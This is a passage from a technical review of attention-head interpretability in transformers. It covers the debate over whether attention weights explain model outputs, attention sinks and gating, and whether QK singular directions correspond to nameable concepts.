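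Some of this may be due to the set-up, which used a fairly small dictionary with unreliable labels and ignored rotary embeddings. But similar problems are likely in other set-ups, because features in superposition overlap. Almost every pair therefore has some nonzero entry, including pairs that never occur together in real text, and training does not push the model to remove entries that never affect a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same kind of interference when they tried to read the weights between transcoder features without a prompt.

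QK attribution on a real prompt avoids most of this noise, because a pair counts only if both of its features are active. But working prompt by prompt loses the main advantage of the token tables, which was finding errors like "keep … at mind" that nobody would have thought to test.

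## Fourth view: attention patterns do not explain what a model does

Token tables, singular directions and feature pairs are ways to explain why a head attends where it does. Since 2019, critics have asked whether that attention affects the output. In the toy head from "the dogs bark", the QK matrix fully explains why "bark" gives "dogs" 0.995 of its attention. But if the head's OV circuit maps the vector for "dogs" to zero, the head writes almost nothing at "bark". Deleting the head would then hardly affect the model's next word, even though the explanation of its attention would still be correct.

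"Explain" therefore has two senses in this debate. A researcher can explain what caused an attention pattern, or use the pattern to explain an output. The QK matrix helps with the first, but whether the pattern explains the output also depends on the OV circuit, the other heads and every later layer.

### The 2019 experiments

The dispute began with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly tested models in which such a network processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. People often displayed the attention weights as a heatmap and took the highlighted words to be the reason for the prediction.

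Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word while the attention stays fixed. The other was the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leaving words out. A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. In a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was only about 0.1.

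They then kept the word vectors and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the model attended to "waste", and the alternative weights shifted attention to "was" without changing the prediction. Such alternatives were easy to find in most tasks. The main exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words probably decide the positive cases.

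In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors represent. They trained classifiers with five or ten classes on reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers, then set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Removing the item with the most attention usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in models that weigh whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, removing the top sentence changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of cases.

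Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks items well, removing those with the most attention first should change the decision in few steps. Sixteen of their models used a recurrent or convolutional network to mix information between words before applying attention. In ten of these, removing items by a gradient ranking changed the decision sooner for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

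Jain and Wallace found the same contrast. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word alone, τ for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The low τ therefore seems to come largely from what the vectors contain. In a recurrent network, the vector at "waste" can carry information from the whole review, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to the word.

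### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, and the model reduces them to a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

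Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed the attention weights to be equal for every word. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. A task that doesn't need attention can't settle whether attention explains anything.
- They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a good deal, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.
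- They gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the recurrent model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first while attending differently. This was possible, but the resulting weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

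The second models kept their accuracy. On film reviews, one scored 0.906 even though its attention differed from the original model's by, on average, well over half the maximum possible on the measure used. The simpler model scored 0.700 when guided by more extreme weights from this procedure, worse than with equal weights. For anemia, however, these weights worked as well as the originals.

The results suggest that trained attention weights contain information about which words are useful for a task, but that other attention weights can lead to the same prediction. The simpler model's success doesn't prove that the original model relied on those words in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its prediction. They think attention may still provide plausible explanations,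 but they advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side of the dispute has definitive theoretical support, since both rely mainly on experiments.

The objection about cutting the link between attention weights and the matrices that produce them is especially strong for someone reading QK matrices. A head with one strong pair of singular directions can rank the tokens in only two orders, so it cannot produce most of the patterns that an unrestricted search could find. But this limit matters only for the question of what the head could have done. To test whether the output depends on the attention, a researcher can set the attention weights to any values and check whether the output changes.

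### From recurrent networks to transformers

Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and self-attention, both standard in transformers, might behave differently. Jain and Wallace tested the scaled dot products that transformers use and got similar results, but still used a single attention layer.

The mixing problem applies here too, because after the first layer the vector at "dogs" already contains material from other positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), using BERT, a Google transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads in which tokens can attend in both directions. A token's own contribution to the vector at its position fell with each layer, though it usually stayed larger than any other single token's. So the word labels on a late-layer heatmap can still be roughly right, but they become less reliable with depth.

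Information in a transformer also has more ways to bypass any one attention pattern. In the 2019 models, everything the final layer received had passed through the same weighted average. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and the residual stream carries information past each of them. But a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, which leaves less room to change the attention weights without changing the output than a yes-or-no answer does. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that even in the earlier experiments, shuffling the weights did more damage when the model had to pick a name from a news article.

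### Large weights on short vectors

A head adds Σ_j A(i,j) t_j to the residual stream at position i, where t_j = W_O W_V x_j is the OV circuit's output for position j. Position j therefore contributes a vector of length A(i,j) ‖t_j‖. If a token gets 0.9 of the attention and its t_j has length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.09. A token that gets 0.1 of the attention and whose t_j has length 3 contributes a vector of length 0.3, which is more than three times as long.

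In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, who are not the team that studied weight decay, measured these products in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's input includes a separator token after each paragraph. Earlier researchers had seen heads give this token very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The separator's vectors are short where its weights are large, which keeps the products small. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

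BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Averaged over all heads, rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length. Rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06, so someone looking only at the attention weights would miss this effect.

Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector gives a value-weighted pattern, which takes little compute and usually shows more accurately what a head moves. It still shows only what the head writes. Two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may not use a long vector's direction.

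### Different patterns with the same output

Even exact knowledge of what a head wrote may not reveal where it attended. Take a head at "bark" with one value dimension, and suppose the OV circuit turns "the", "dogs" and "bark" into the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The following patterns all give the same output:

| Attention to "the" | Attention to "dogs" | Attention to "bark" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
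| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, but it can give one arbitrarily close to 0. So "dogs" can receive nearly all of the attention or nearly none of it without affecting anything later in the model.

Brunner and colleagues proved the general result. To change the weights in a row without changing the output, the changes δ_j have to satisfy

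Σ_j δ_j t_j = 0 and Σ_j δ_j = 0

The vectors t_j span at most d_head dimensions, so the first equation imposes at most d_head conditions, and the second adds one more. With n tokens, at least n − d_head − 1 independent changes to the weights satisfy both equations. All the weights start out positive, so any of these changes leaves them positive if it is small enough. For a head with 128 dimensions at the end of a 10,000-token text, the pattern could change in at least 9,871 independent directions with no effect.

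Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes the part of the pattern that the values cancel. In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and differ more as texts get longer. Effective attention does not show the middle-layer peak on the separator, which agrees with the value-weighted patterns.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison on BERT models trained for five language tasks. Under effective attention, the estimated share of heads' patterns that were mainly vertical stripes fell from 31.8% to 13.0% in a paraphrase task, but only from 17.6% to 14.6% in a sentence-sentiment task. Attention to the separator token mostly faded, but attention to the classification token did not. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues had found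 that both tokens contribute little, so the two corrections don't always agree.

Effective attention is also harder to interpret than its name suggests. In the example with "bark", all three patterns have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). These numbers don't sum to one, and they give "bark" more weight than "dogs" even when the head attended only to "dogs". One can calculate effective attention from the head's output and the vectors t_j alone, so it can't contain any more information about where the head attended than those already provide.

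*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof considers how a head uses its weights but ignores how it computes them. The size of the keys limits which patterns are possible, so some of the alternatives may not be available to the head. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, go further and claim that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect. They define "efficient attention", which they say forms a probability distribution and has a causal role in predicting outputs. Even if they are right, this defends only a processed version of attention in tasks where context matters, and doesn't justify treating the raw weights as an explanation.

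The proof also applies to one text at a time. If the value at "dogs" alone changed from 1 to 5, the first pattern in the table would give an output of 5 and the last would still give 1. A QK matrix describes how a head attends across many texts, where those two patterns would have very different effects.

### Why heads attend to the first token

In plots of attention heads from most large language models, people first notice a bright stripe on the first token, called an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a model in which the first token receives 46.7% of all attention, averaged over the layers, and 83% in one layer. That token is often just a marker for the start of the text.

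When nothing in the text matches, a head can write very little by attending to such a token, if the token's value vector is short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token has unusually short values and keys. Its key can still score highly because a dot product also depends on the angle between the vectors, and the key lies close to the direction of the queries. A key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 to the query scores nearly twice as high as a key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1.

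The sink works like a threshold. Suppose a marker stands before "the dogs bark", has a value of zero and scores b from some query. Let Z be the sum of exp(score) over the other available tokens. Each of those tokens then gets

exp(score) / (Z + exp(b)) = [exp(score) / Z] · σ(log Z − b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The first factor is the ordinary attention weight without the sink. The second lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every token in the row, so it turns the whole head up or down. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this identity for a version of attention in which the sink is a learned number instead of a token.

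If b is 3 in the toy head, the factor for "bark" is 405.4 / 425.5, or about 0.95, and "dogs" keeps nearly all its attention. For the query "dogs", which matches nothing, both available scores are 0, so the factor is 2 / 22.1, or about 0.09. The head writes very little at that position, whereas without the sink it would have averaged "the" and "dogs".

The ratios between the other tokens' attention weights don't depend on the sink, so one can leave it out to see which of those tokens the head attends to most. But the sink's share is still useful because it indicates how active the head was. In the row for "dogs", rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one would show an even split between two words, even though the head takes almost nothing from either.

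The output also depends heavily on the sink, even though the sink's value is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models break down on long streams of text when the first few tokens are dropped from memory. In the toy row for "dogs", removing the sink raises the weight on each of the two words from 0.045 to 0.5.

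Researchers have several largely compatible explanations for why models learn sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing when that is useful. It adds the condition that the sink's value vector must be small, which makes the idea testable.

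*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the first token's role as a sink to the causal mask. Every later position can attend to the first token, and no other token changes its vector, so it is a stable place to put spare attention. The mask can't be the full explanation, because BERT's separator token behaves similarly without one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text, sinks move around and often land on mask tokens or white space. Performance improved when the researchers added a token that stays in one place.

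Some researchers dispute that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites a recent analysis in which the sink carries structured, global information that shapes the output. If so, one has to check the value vectors before treating attention to a sink as inactivity.

### Removing the sink

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* removes most of the sink by giving each head another way to stay quiet. The head computes its attention as usual, giving an output y_i, and then multiplies each entry by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the query token:

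gated output = σ(W_g x_i) ⊙ y_i

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and W_g is a learned matrix. With the gate, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in the layer with the strong sink. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the Qwen3.5 models use such a gate in the quarter of their layers that have full attention.

This is good evidence that heads use the sink to avoid writing, because the sink largely goes away once they have an alternative. The patterns also look cleaner, but they aren't necessarily a better guide to what the head contributes, because the gate acts after the softmax and the pattern doesn't show its effect. For example, a gated version of the toy head could split its attention evenly at "dogs" and then close the gate. The heatmap would show attention of 0.5 on each word even though the head wrote nothing.

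Value-weighted patterns also need a correction for the gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) stresses that the gate can let some entries of the output through and block others, rather than shrinking them all by one factor, so two tokens with equal attention and equally long value vectors may contribute very different amounts.

### When a pattern can be read directly

The framework of Elhage and colleagues supports a position between trusting attention patterns and dismissing them. In their one-layer models, each head acts independently, so the pattern and the OV table together are enough to work out precisely what the attention did. This becomes harder when heads use the output of earlier heads.

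In "the dogs near the cat bark", suppose a first-layer head at "near" puts 0.9 of its attention on "dogs" and copies information from it. A second-layer head at "bark" then puts 0.8 of its attention on "near". Through the two heads, "bark" receives information from "dogs" with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, although the second head's pattern points to "near". Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. They found that these pairs matter little in small two-layer models, but a deep model can form far more of them.

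Composition can also mislead someone who only wants to know why a head attended to a position. An induction head's pattern shows the right position, but not that the head attends there because of what an earlier head wrote at that position.

Finding out whether attention matters in a large model therefore requires changing it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) does this in GPT-2, OPT and two Llama 3.2 models. It first verifies that an intervention moves attention, by 16 to 24% of the total, and then tests whether the model's behavior changes in the predicted direction. Without the first check, a null result could simply mean that the intervention failed to move attention. The second is needed because a shift in attention isn't evidence of any effect on behavior.

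Kamath and colleagues' steering experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that attention affects the answer on a few prompts. But the "Aunt Sally" heads had more influence when the researchers froze the other heads' attention patterns, so how much a head's attention matters seems to depend on whether the rest of the model can compensate.

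## Do a head's main directions correspond to concepts?

Even if attention is a poor guide to a model's output, a researcher may still want to know why a head attends where it does. On the low-rank view, low rank is what makes heads legible, so the singular directions of a QK matrix should stand for concepts a person can name, such as "verb" on the query side and "noun" on the key side. Researchers could then get a head's features from its weights with a singular value decomposition. On the feature view, the singular directions are only a convenient set of axes, so researchers have to find the features some other way, usually by training a sparse autoencoder, which takes far more compute and leaves part of every vector unexplained.

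### Why singular directions and features can differ

The algebra doesn't force a head's main directions to match concepts, because the singular directions on each side are at right angles and features in superposition are not. Suppose a head should give a high score when the query and key are both about law or both about medicine, and the model stores "law" as (1, 0) and "medicine" as (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. Adding one matching term for each concept gives a QK matrix with rows (1.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75), whose singular values are 1.5 and 0.5. The first singular direction lies exactly halfway between "law" and "medicine", and the second measures the difference between them. Someone interpreting the head from these directions might label the first "learned professions" and would not find a direction for "law" alone.

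Orthogonal features can go wrong too, if the head treats them equally. Take a 2 × 2 QK matrix with 5 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, where the first axis is "noun" and the second is "verb". The head matches nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. If n and v are a token's readings on the two axes, the score is

5 n_i n_j + 5 v_i v_j = (5/2)(n_i + v_i)(n_j + v_j) + (5/2)(n_i − v_i)(n_j − v_j)

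Both sides are valid singular value decompositions of the same matrix, with both singular values equal to 5. The left side uses the directions "noun" and "verb", and the right side uses "noun plus verb" and "noun minus verb". Any other rotation of these directions is also valid, so which one the software returns depends on rounding errors.

An exact tie is unlikely in a trained model, but a near tie is almost as bad. If training leaves a stray 0.1 in each of the two off-diagonal entries, the singular values become 5.1 and 4.9, and the singular directions are exactly the two mixtures. With strengths of 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 5, the same stray entries turn the directions by less than 3 degrees. A head that matches every token with itself needs many directions of similar strength, so its singular directions are the least likely to correspond to individual concepts.

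The decomposition also depends only on the weights, not on the vectors the model produces on real text. A term with a singular value of 0.1 adds 30 to a score if the two tokens have components of 20 and 15 along its directions, while a term with a singular value of 5 adds only 1 if the components are 0.5 and 0.4. Sorting by singular value would rank the first term below the second, even though it adds more to the score.

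*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) suggests that trained models do store information in their small singular values. It compares the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those that random matrix theory predicts for random weights. The trained matrices depart from this prediction among their smallest singular values as well as their largest. Wherever they depart, the corresponding singular vectors overlap considerably with the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, which describe how the activations vary. The result concerns weight matrices in general, not the QK product specifically, but it is a reason not to discard small singular values as noise.

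### A toy model in which they align

Several studies, including Franco and Crovella's work on the indirect-object task, had assumed that a head's singular directions line up with the features it uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when and why this should happen. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they built a small model whose features can be seen.

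Each feature in this model is a learned direction, and each token is a sum of features that appear at random with random strengths. One part of the model has to recover the feature strengths from the token, which penalizes overlap between features. The other part, an attention head, learns to copy a target pattern. The researchers choose pairs of features, and the target score rises when the query token has one member of a pair and the key token has the other. The features and the head's weights train together.

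Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions form ten pairs of opposite directions. When Franco and colleagues required the head to attend from tokens with feature A to tokens with feature B, the trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, with its query-side direction along A and its key-side direction along B. A and B also became orthogonal to the other 18 features, which shared the remaining eight dimensions. In this model, then, orthogonality doesn't prevent the head's main directions from matching features, because the feature directions change to fit.

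The same happened with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, whose target strengths ran from 26 down to 7. All 40 features aligned with singular directions, and the singular values followed the targets. In a smaller run with four pairs, the strongest pair aligned first, and its query-side direction was in place by about step 1,500 of 10,000. The next direction kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature shifted abruptly. This fits the idea that the feature was becoming orthogonal to the first. The alignment persisted across changes to the number of features, head size, context length and the weight on the attention loss, and it also appeared in a version with rotary position embeddings.

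For a single pair of features x and y, Franco and colleagues prove what the best QK matrix is. It has rank one, and its directions are

u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x and v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y

where Σ_X = X X^T, the columns of X are all the query-side features, and Σ_Y is the same for the key side. If the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and u points exactly along x. Otherwise u tilts away from features that overlap with x.

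For example, let "verb" be (1, 0) and "plural" be (0.6, 0.8). A head that should respond to "verb" and ignore "plural" needs u proportional to (1, −0.75), because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. This u is the right detector for "verb", but it is 37 degrees away from the direction in which the model stores "verb" (a cosine of 0.8). Someone who named u by the features nearest to it would call it "verb, but not plural". Multiplying u by Σ_X recovers a multiple of (1, 0), the stored direction.

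How much this matters depends on how uneven the features of real models are. A further theorem guarantees approximate alignment, but only when features are slightly uneven. On the paper's measure, where 0 means perfectly even, the bound is informative only below about 0.11 if both sides are equally uneven. Franco and colleagues estimated the measure for GPT-2 Small from sparse autoencoder features and got values from 10 to 55, depending on the layer, which are too high for the theorem to guarantee anything about that model.

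To cover this range by experiment, they froze the features of the toy model, stretched them along one random direction and trained only the head. Even near the top of GPT-2's range, the mean cosine between a feature and its closest singular direction stayed above 0.75, and correcting for the tilt improved it significantly. However, each feature was matched to the closest of ten orthogonal directions, and even a random vector in ten dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.61 when matched this way. The alignment was therefore better than chance, but by less than a figure of 0.75 suggests.

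The toy model also favors alignment in other ways. Whenever the head had several pairs to learn, the researchers gave the pairs different target strengths, so near ties never arose. Each feature belonged to only one pair. Only one head read the features, so they could become orthogonal to suit that head, whereas GPT-2 Small has 144 heads reading from one residual stream.

When the head had more pairs to learn than dimensions, the weakest pairs shared its last singular direction, while the other directions still matched single features. Such a head can treat a feature from one pair as a feature from another, much as the skip-trigram heads of Elhage and colleagues produce "keep … at mind".

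### Evidence from Pythia and GPT-2

In a language model, Franco and colleagues could test alignment only through one of its consequences. If each feature pair has its own singular direction, and two tokens contain only a few of the features that a head responds to, then only a few of the terms σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j) should be large. This prediction is about relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

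They measured how concentrated the terms are with

S = (average of |term|)² / (average of term²)

S is 1 when all n terms have the same size and 1/n when only one is nonzero. Four terms of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give 2² / 16 = 0.25. In the toy model, S fell during training for tokens that contained the relevant features and stayed much higher for tokens that didn't.

Pythia-160M is an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Franco and colleagues used them to follow 12 heads on one indirect-object sentence, about Simon giving Andrew a basketball. Averaged over the heads, S fell along a curve like the toy model's. By the end of training, one to four singular directions typically accounted for the relative attention, well below the roughly nine expected if the terms were random. Some heads became much less sparse than others. For GPT-2, they averaged over 128 prompts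 and again found small counts in most cases, in line with the earlier work on that model.

As a control, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated Pythia's singular directions while keeping the singular values, and therefore the rank, the same, and the sparsity disappeared. In the trained heads, the largest terms often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. So a few dominant singular values can't be the cause of the sparsity, which depends on the directions learned in training. This supports the idea that singular directions are meaningful, but it counts against the claim that low rank makes them meaningful.

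The random rotation does not rule out another explanation. The residual vectors of language models tend to cluster around certain directions, and a singular direction could align with one of these instead of with a concept. A random rotation would destroy that alignment too. Franco and colleagues raise this possibility and say that more work is needed.

Sparse terms don't come with names, either, and the study did not examine features in real models. ACC++ tried to describe its signals but failed for most of those in Gemma-2 2B. *Beyond Components*, which splits heads and MLP layers into singular directions, reports several independent computations within a single head. According to Franco and colleagues, its interventions on individual directions can switch these computations on or off. This shows that the directions have separate effects, which is necessary but not sufficient for them to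 be concepts.

### Starting from the concept

One can also pick a concept first and then look for the directions that carry it. Andrew Lee and colleagues do this in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* with the matrix ΔC, the average of q k^T over matching keys minus its average over non-matching ones. They define a feature's rank as the number of ΔC's largest singular values whose squares make up 99% of the total.

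The directions along which queries and keys match are singular directions of ΔC, not of the QK matrix. They depend on the inputs, so a direction that never occurs in real text can't appear among them. Equal singular values also cause fewer problems, because rotating the directions within a subspace leaves the subspace unchanged.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on single heads that they trained to find one item out of 16. Each item had a label and two hidden properties, and each property consisted of several independent coordinates. The query contained one item's properties, and the head had to return that item's label. The method recovered the number of coordinates in both properties as long as the two properties together had fewer dimensions than the head.

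In one case a property had three coordinates, each 1 or −1. Projected onto the recovered subspace, the keys formed clusters at the corners of a cube, and the queries fell on the same corners. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the subspaces of both properties moved all the attention from one item to the other. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect, except when the two properties took up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because a random subspace of that size then covers nearly the same space.

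These heads also make it harder to say what counts as one concept. When the coordinates were continuous and the head had enough dimensions, its QK matrix matched each coordinate separately, even though the experimenters had defined the whole group as one property.

The finding that each category had rank one in Llama 3.1-8B's list-searching heads looks like excellent news for anyone who hopes for one direction per concept, but the calculation nearly guarantees it. Every prompt used for "fruit" asks for fruit, so the query is much the same each time. If q hardly varies, ΔC is close to

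q̄ (k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)^T

where q̄ is the average query and k̄⁺ and k̄⁻ are the average keys for fruits and for everything else. A product of two vectors has rank one whatever the head does. The interventions, which moved attention from one category to another, are better evidence.

The task with objects in labeled boxes avoids this problem. To isolate order, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object and shuffled the nine object–box pairs. Most heads used two or three dimensions for order, though nine places in a list could have taken up about nine. To isolate the object's identity, they replaced the queried object in a copy of each prompt. Identity took up nine or ten dimensions, and this number leveled off as they added objects, so it doesn't simply reflect how many objects they used.

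No single direction in these heads carries "place in the list", even though a person would consider it one concept. The researchers tested the order subspace by asking about objects they had not used as queries to compute it. Swapping coordinates in the subspace still moved attention, while random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect. They ran the same kinds of intervention on Qwen 3-4B.

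The subspaces also split each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In the researchers' example, identity contributed more than order, and a good deal of the score remained unexplained. The split reveals small errors that the softmax would hide, such as order contributing to the wrong box's score. Where the two subspaces overlap, the result depends on which one the researchers remove first.

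Another weakness is that queries and keys can be rewritten with an invertible matrix M in a way that leaves every score the same but turns ΔC into M ΔC M⁻¹. This preserves the exact rank but can change the singular values unless M is a rotation, so the 99% rule could count a different number of dimensions in an equivalent model. The singular directions of the QK matrix stay the same under this rewriting.

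### Naming directions by their nearest tokens

An older way to attach concepts to singular directions is to list the tokens whose embeddings are closest to each direction. According to Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, Millidge and Black showed in 2022 that the output directions of OV matrices are often interpretable when read this way, and that some heads are specific to a single topic. Molina also included the input directions and examined three of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small.

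The results depended heavily on the layer. Molina found no interpretable OV heads in the first layer and one in the sixth, which dealt with politics and chemistry. In the last layer, nine of the 12 heads were interpretable, with themes such as gender words, place names, and first and last names. One head concerned jobs and industries, and its singular directions paired "Dairy" with "USDA" and "trading" with "Sales".

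The method would probably produce this pattern whatever the model's middle layers represent. The last layer writes to the residual stream just before the model turns it into a prediction, so its output directions should lie close to those of tokens. A direction in the middle of the model might represent a concept that no token names, such as "inside a quotation". Failing to find a theme among the nearest tokens is therefore weak evidence that a direction has no meaning.

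There is less evidence for QK matrices. Molina found a few clear associations in one first-layer head, such as between words from program code and "Python", but found no head with a consistent theme. In the last layer, the query-side directions showed the same themes as the OV matrices, while the key-side directions showed no clear pattern. For those heads, a reader could tell which queries a term responds to, but not what it makes them attend to.

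Molina also multiplied the whole QK matrices of the first layer by the embeddings of common nouns. Three heads gave their highest scores to the noun itself, so that "time" attended to "time" and "Time". These heads follow a simple rule even though their singular directions have no obvious theme. Nearly equal singular values could explain this, since a head that matches all tokens equally well has no preferred directions, but Molina did not report the values.

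The signs also make a pair of directions harder to interpret. Flipping both signs leaves the term unchanged, so Molina kept the sign that brought the output direction closest to some token, which is reasonable for an OV matrix. But in a QK matrix, a term raises the score when both readings are positive and also when both are negative, so one pair of directions can encode two unrelated rules, one for positive readings and one for negative readings.

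Recent work of this kind has moved further from attention scores. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at ICML 2026, decomposes the weights of MLP layers and reports interpretable rank-one pieces. Much of the evidence that singular directions are readable therefore comes from OV and MLP weights. It is weak evidence about QK matrices, because they act on two tokens at once.

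### What a fair test would need

People are good at finding a theme in a list of words, so a study has to show that singular directions are easier to name than other directions. Molina judged the lists by eye and reports no such comparison. Comparing the head with a random matrix of the same shape is a weak test, because passing it shows only that training gave the head some structure. The random matrix should at least have the same rank and singular values as the head's matrix.

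A stricter baseline rotates the directions within the subspace that the head reads from. If a head reads ten directions that all relate to food, any mixture of them will produce a list of food words, so getting such a list from a singular direction doesn't show that the direction is special. Franco and colleagues come closest to this control with their rotated matrices, but they used the matrices to test sparsity, not whether the directions correspond to concepts. Lee and colleagues used random subspaces to test whether the right subspace moves attention, which doesn't show which directions within it are the natural ones.

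The labels need their own control, which is to shuffle them among a head's directions. If they fit just as well after shuffling, they are too vague to be useful. The judge in ACC++ did something similar by comparing passages where a signal was strong with random passages, but neither Molina nor the two 2026 papers on alignment and contrastive covariances shuffled labels. The labels should also predict where the head attends on new text. Lee and colleagues used new prompts, but with the same templates. Friedman and colleagues tested rules on held-out passages, but their rules came from learned features and predicted a head's output instead of its attention.

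Llama's category and box heads could be used to settle whether a head's main directions correspond to concepts. Earlier work used contrastive covariances to locate concepts in these heads without decomposing their QK matrices. One could map the concept directions and the head's QK singular directions into the same space, correct for uneven inputs, and measure how much of each concept lies along one or two singular directions. The baseline would be the same measurement using directions rotated within the head's own subspace.

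If the singular directions did clearly better than the rotated directions across many heads and concepts, and their labels predicted attention on new text, researchers could read features from the weights. If they did no better, they would be only a convenient set of axes, and researchers would have to find the features another way. The test should use heads with well-separated singular values, because in a head with near ties the singular directions would fail even if the low-rank view were otherwise right.

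## Is the single head the right unit to interpret?

Researchers usually study one head at a time, whether they look for concepts in singular directions or use token tables or feature pairs. This is convenient because each head has its own QK matrix and softmax. But no short description of a head will be right if the head does several unrelated jobs, and any description of it alone will be incomplete if it shares a job with other heads.

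### One head with three jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an interactive tool that shows what a head does across a large, varied sample of text. Anthropic's researchers already knew one of these heads, in an early layer, from work on how the model tracks line width. The head attends from a newline to the previous newline, with help from character-counting heads in the preceding layer.

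On ordinary text, the same head does two other things. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from later pieces of long words to earlier ones, for instance from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviors cover most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at.

Tokens that look different to a person may still produce similar queries and keys, in which case the three behaviors would be one job. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it writes the most. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Years, words and newlines formed separate clusters in all three sets. The researchers treat this as a hint, because vectors can differ along a direction that doesn't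 affect the attention score. Based on the clusters and the attention patterns together, they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs.

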